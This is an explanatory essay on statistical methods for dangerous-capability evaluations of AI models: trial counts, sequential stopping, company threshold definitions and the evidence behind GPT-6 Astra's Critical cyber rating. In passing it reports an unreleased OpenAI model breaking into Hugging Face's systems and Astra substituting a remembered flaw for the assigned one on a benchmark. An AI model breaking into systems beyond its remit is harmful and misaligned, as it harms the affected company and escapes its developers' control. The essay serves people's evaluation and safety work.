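Once each model has had a few dozen trials, evaluators usually learn more about a trend by testing more models or adding easier tasks than by repeating the same test. Deciding that a threshold is near also requires judging which mistake would be worse. If missing a dangerous capability would be much worse than a false alarm, a developer should start taking precautions when the capability is possible but unconfirmed, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

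### More trials or more models?

A model's measured log-odds of success can be off the trend for two reasons. Its trials may have gone unusually well or badly, and the model may really be better or worse at the task than its release date suggests. The variances of the two errors add up:

total variance = τ² + 1/(np(1 − p))

Here τ is the standard deviation of the scatter between models. More trials shrink only the second term. The table assumes a true rate of 30%, τ = 1, and six models spaced one generation apart.

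| Trials per model | Sampling error | Total error | Standard error of growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Going from 10 to 30 trials per model reduces the error in the growth rate by about 11%, and going from 30 to 100 reduces it by another 5%. Testing twelve models over the same period, with ten trials each, would reduce the error to 0.22, which is lower than the error from testing six models with unlimited trials.

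Extra checkpoints of the same model help less because they share most of their training and therefore most of their scatter. If the scatter of two checkpoints has a correlation of 0.8, running ten trials on each gives an error only about 4% smaller than running twenty trials on one. Checkpoints are more useful for noticing early that a model has crossed the threshold.

More trials are still worthwhile when success is rare. At a true rate of 3%, the sampling error is about 1.9 with ten trials and 0.6 with a hundred, so it can easily exceed the scatter between models. More trials also help when models differ little. If the scatter is only 0.3, it takes about 53 trials at a 30% success rate to bring the sampling error down to the same size. And if the question is whether one existing model has crossed a threshold, scatter between models doesn't matter, and every extra trial helps.

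### Tasks of graded difficulty

In a logistic fit, a trial is most informative when the model succeeds about half the time, and it provides 25 times as much information then as when the model succeeds 1% of the time. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time, and evaluators also have four easier versions, each easier than the last by 1.5 in log-odds. The model would succeed at those about 4%, 17%, 48% and 80% of the time. Running each of the five tasks six times would measure the model's ability with a standard error of about 0.5 in log-odds. If evaluators instead spent all thirty trials on the dangerous task, the model would probably fail every one.

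Evaluators can use the easier tasks to measure the model's position on the scale, but they have to assume the size of the last step until some model succeeds at it.

ARC Evals, now called METR, built an example protocol around such a scale. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to months, with each level four times as long as the one below. Evaluators average the success rates within each level, add the averages to get a total, L, and convert that to a time horizon of 4^L/60 hours. For example, a model with averages of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and 0% on the others, has a total of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If a model scores well on month-long tasks but poorly on short ones, evaluators should treat the total as misleading and look for a fault.

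### Stopping when the answer is clear

Evaluators can also save trials by deciding as they go whether they need more. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) traces this approach, called sequential testing, to Abraham Wald's work on quality control in the 1940s. Wald's test compares two success rates, say 5% and 30%. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of 30% by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74. The evaluator stops when the ratio goes above 19 or below 1/19, which keeps the chance of each kind of error to about 5%.

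Ten straight failures end this test in favour of a 5% success rate, and two successes in the first four trials end it in favour of 30%. The test takes about 15 trials on average if the true rate is 5% and about 10 if it is 30%, whereas a test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates needs 24. If the true rate is between 5% and 30%, the test can run much longer, so evaluators should also set a maximum number of trials.

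Checking an ordinary confidence interval repeatedly raises the chance of wrongly declaring a model safe. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 30%, and an evaluator will declare it safe if the one-sided 95% upper limit falls below 30%. An evaluator who checks only once, after 10, 20 or 30 trials, will wrongly declare the model safe about 3% of the time. Checking at all three points raises this to almost 7%. ARC Evals therefore recommends a correction for early stopping. Under its protocol, evaluators who can't show that a model is below a threshold must either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above it.

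Bayesian results don't need this correction if the analyst fixes the prior in advance, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data. Pilditch, who works at AISI, used this property in optstop, a free software package that stops testing a task, or a whole group of tasks, when the credible interval for the success rate is narrow enough. In Pilditch's experiments, the 97% interval had to be less than 5 percentage points wide. The package can also stop testing when the interval is barely shrinking.

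Pilditch tested the package on nine combinations of benchmark, AI model and scoring method, each with about 200 tasks and ten runs per task. The pass/fail tests were MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge). The other combinations used WritingBench, which grades writing from 0 to 10. Every run went to completion while the software recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores by at most 2.2 percentage points.

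These savings came from large suites. The pass/fail test still needed 318 trials on MATH and 815 on GPQA. For a single task with a true success rate of 30%, narrowing the interval to 5 points would take roughly 1,600 trials, so optstop would never stop a ten-trial test of a cyber range for being precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that smaller designs may save fewer trials, but that even a few can be worth saving when each is long and expensive.

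Stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare, so optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Without this safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% in a simulation where the true rate was about 0.7%. With the safeguard, it ran 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

However, that simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, while the released version applies it only below 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would be above the 1% limit, so the default setting might miss the case the simulation was meant to cover. The intervals can also be too narrow. In another of Pilditch's simulations, 94% intervals from the same kind of statistical model contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators should probably raise the limit and set a minimum number of trials.

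### How companies define thresholds

Companies write almost all their thresholds in words, without giving a success rate or a number of trials. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the cyber thresholds of the forum's members. Most concern either helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or carrying out a whole attack without human help. According to the report, companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help, or on how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

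Some threshold definitions are easier to test than others. Meta's includes the automated compromise of a company-sized network protected by best practices, which evaluators could roughly simulate on a cyber range. Google's refers to enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which no single test can measure.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It does give numbers for automated AI research, where a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

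OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two main capability levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

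### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases the rating on benchmarks, a few long expert-supervised tests and Irregular's results. The long tests came closest to the definition. In these tests, OpenAI gave the model a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. Experts monitored them for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas.

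Astra produced a working attack on a widely used web browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted the attack to that release in another 12 hours. It also broke the security of a hardened operating-system kernel, the core of the system, within 12 hours.

These runs prove that the capability exists, but they are little evidence of how often Astra would succeed. One success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, using a one-sided 95% limit. OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" evaluations of this kind but describes results for only two targets, so readers can't tell whether any others failed.

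In a new internal test of software components like those OpenAI uses to contain its models, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks that score may be inflated because the model had seen some old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark with flaws published after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

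OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold by judging all the evidence together, and no calculation could have replaced that judgment. Irregular's finding that no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target counts against the conclusion, since the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems or a new strategy against hardened targets. AISI's later results on Zero Energy support OpenAI's conclusion.

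### When a low success rate matters

Because an attacker who can retry needs only one success, even thirty straight failures aren't reassuring. They are compatible with a true rate of 9.5%, at which 20 independent attempts have an 86% chance of at least one success. In general, if a model fails n trials, its chance of succeeding at least once in k further attempts could be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

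If an evaluator runs n trials without a success, the upper limit, at 95% confidence, on an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 95%. After thirty straight failures, for example, the evaluator can't rule out at that confidence level that an attacker with thirty attempts would have a 95% chance of success. Lowering the limit to 5% for an attacker with 20 attempts would take about 1,170 straight failures.

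The upper limit is a worst case. With a uniform prior and 30 failures so far, the average chance of at least one success in 20 more attempts is 20/51, or 39%. Repeated attempts may also help an attacker less than the formula implies. A failed attack on a real network can alert the defenders, and repetition won't help if one missing skill causes every failure.

The threat determines whether evaluators should look for any success or measure the average success rate. ARC Evals chose the average because its tasks were mostly routine steps, and an autonomous AI would have to chain dozens of them together. A model that completes each step 10% of the time would almost never complete the chain. Counting a single success as enough also gives unstable results. If a model's true success rate is 7% and each test has ten trials, two tests would disagree about half the time, and a developer could rerun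 the test until it got the result it wanted. For an attack that needs to work only once, ARC Evals suggests giving the agent perhaps ten times the budget and letting the agent decide how to divide it among attempts.

### Best estimate, upper bound or early warning

Suppose a developer wants precautions in place when a model's true success rate reaches 30%, and each model gets ten trials. The developer could act when the observed rate reaches 30%, or when the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate reaches 30%, which happens after a single success.

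The developer could also use an easier task as an early warning. If the log-odds of success are 2 higher on that task, a model at the threshold would succeed at it 76% of the time. The developer could leave a safety margin by acting at five successes in ten trials. The table shows how often each rule would lead the developer to act.

| Rule | True rate 2% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
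|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.1% | 7% | 62% | 95% |
| Upper bound | 18% | 65% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Easier test with a margin | 0.5% | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A rule based on the best estimate fails to flag a model exactly at the threshold 38% of the time. A rule based on the upper bound rarely misses such a model, but it often flags models with a 2% success rate. A rule based on the easier task makes few errors of either kind, as long as the assumed difficulty gap between the tasks is right. If the easier task is only 0.5 easier for a particular model, this rule detects a 30% success rate on the dangerous task just 40% of the time or so.

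The relative costs of the two errors determine how much evidence a developer should require. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed crossing, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a crossing exceeds:

F / (F + M)

With a uniform prior, the probability that the true success rate is above 30% is 2% after no successes in ten trials, 11% after one, 31% after two and 57% after three. A developer can err by waiting when the rate is above 30% or by acting when it is below. One who considers these errors equally bad should act after three successes, as under the best-estimate rule. One who considers the first error 20 times worse should act after one success, and one who considers it more than about 50 times worse should act even after none.

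These rules concern the model already tested, and evaluators need to raise the alarm earlier to have precautions ready for the next one. With the generational jumps assumed in the Bayesian model (a mean of 1 in log-odds and a standard deviation of 1.5), a true success rate of 5% means a 10% chance that the next model succeeds more than 50% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3, a true rate of 0.8% gives the same chance. A model with a 5% success rate fails all ten trials 60% of the time, so direct tests are unlikely to give enough warning.

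Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds meant to show that a model could reach a critical level before Google's next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. Under an earlier Anthropic policy, if a model could not reach an easier milestone, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out the model having reached the threshold for automated AI research.

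A decision rule can't correct for a threshold set in the wrong place. ARC Evals expects most of the uncertainty to be about where the threshold should be, so it sees little benefit in raising confidence from 95% to 99% about which side of the threshold a model is on.

### False alarms and missed crossings

OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of acting on an upper bound. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It tightened security, paused Astra work that did not meet the new rules, and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. It confirmed the Critical rating less than four weeks later, when it released the model with stronger safeguards.

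The delay and the safeguards were expensive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI took these steps partly because of Astra and partly because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its main safety document.

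A false alarm can impose the same burdens for no benefit. It can also keep a model from defenders, who could use it to find and fix the flaws that attackers would look for. For cyber capabilities, Google recommends only a moderate level of protection against model theft, because automated defences may limit the harm and stricter security would slow innovation. Anthropic worries that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. Some misuse is also reversible. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's thresholds, predicts that people will notice small-scale misuse before it becomes large, and a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

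But a developer can't withdraw a model after thieves have copied it or after publishing its parameters. Waiting until release can also be too late, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Thresholds that require full automation may also be too high. The same critique calls OpenAI's Critical level extremely demanding and warns that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work.

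Early action is easiest to justify when the first measures are cheap and reversible, such as more testing, tighter access and closer monitoring. Long pauses and permanent restrictions should require stronger evidence. Anthropic similarly suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated AI research could trigger less demanding precautions. ARC Evals recommends very cautious early thresholds for the same reason. When a model reaches one, the usual response should be to delay and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards.

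This approach lets developers explain away every alarm. If Google's experts decide that a model is still far from the critical level, the company may raise the alert threshold that the model has just passed. That can be reasonable, because a false alarm is evidence that the threshold was too low. But a developer under commercial pressure could redesign the tests to get the result it wants. ARC Evals therefore recommends that independent experts, and where possible the public, examine the new tests and their results.
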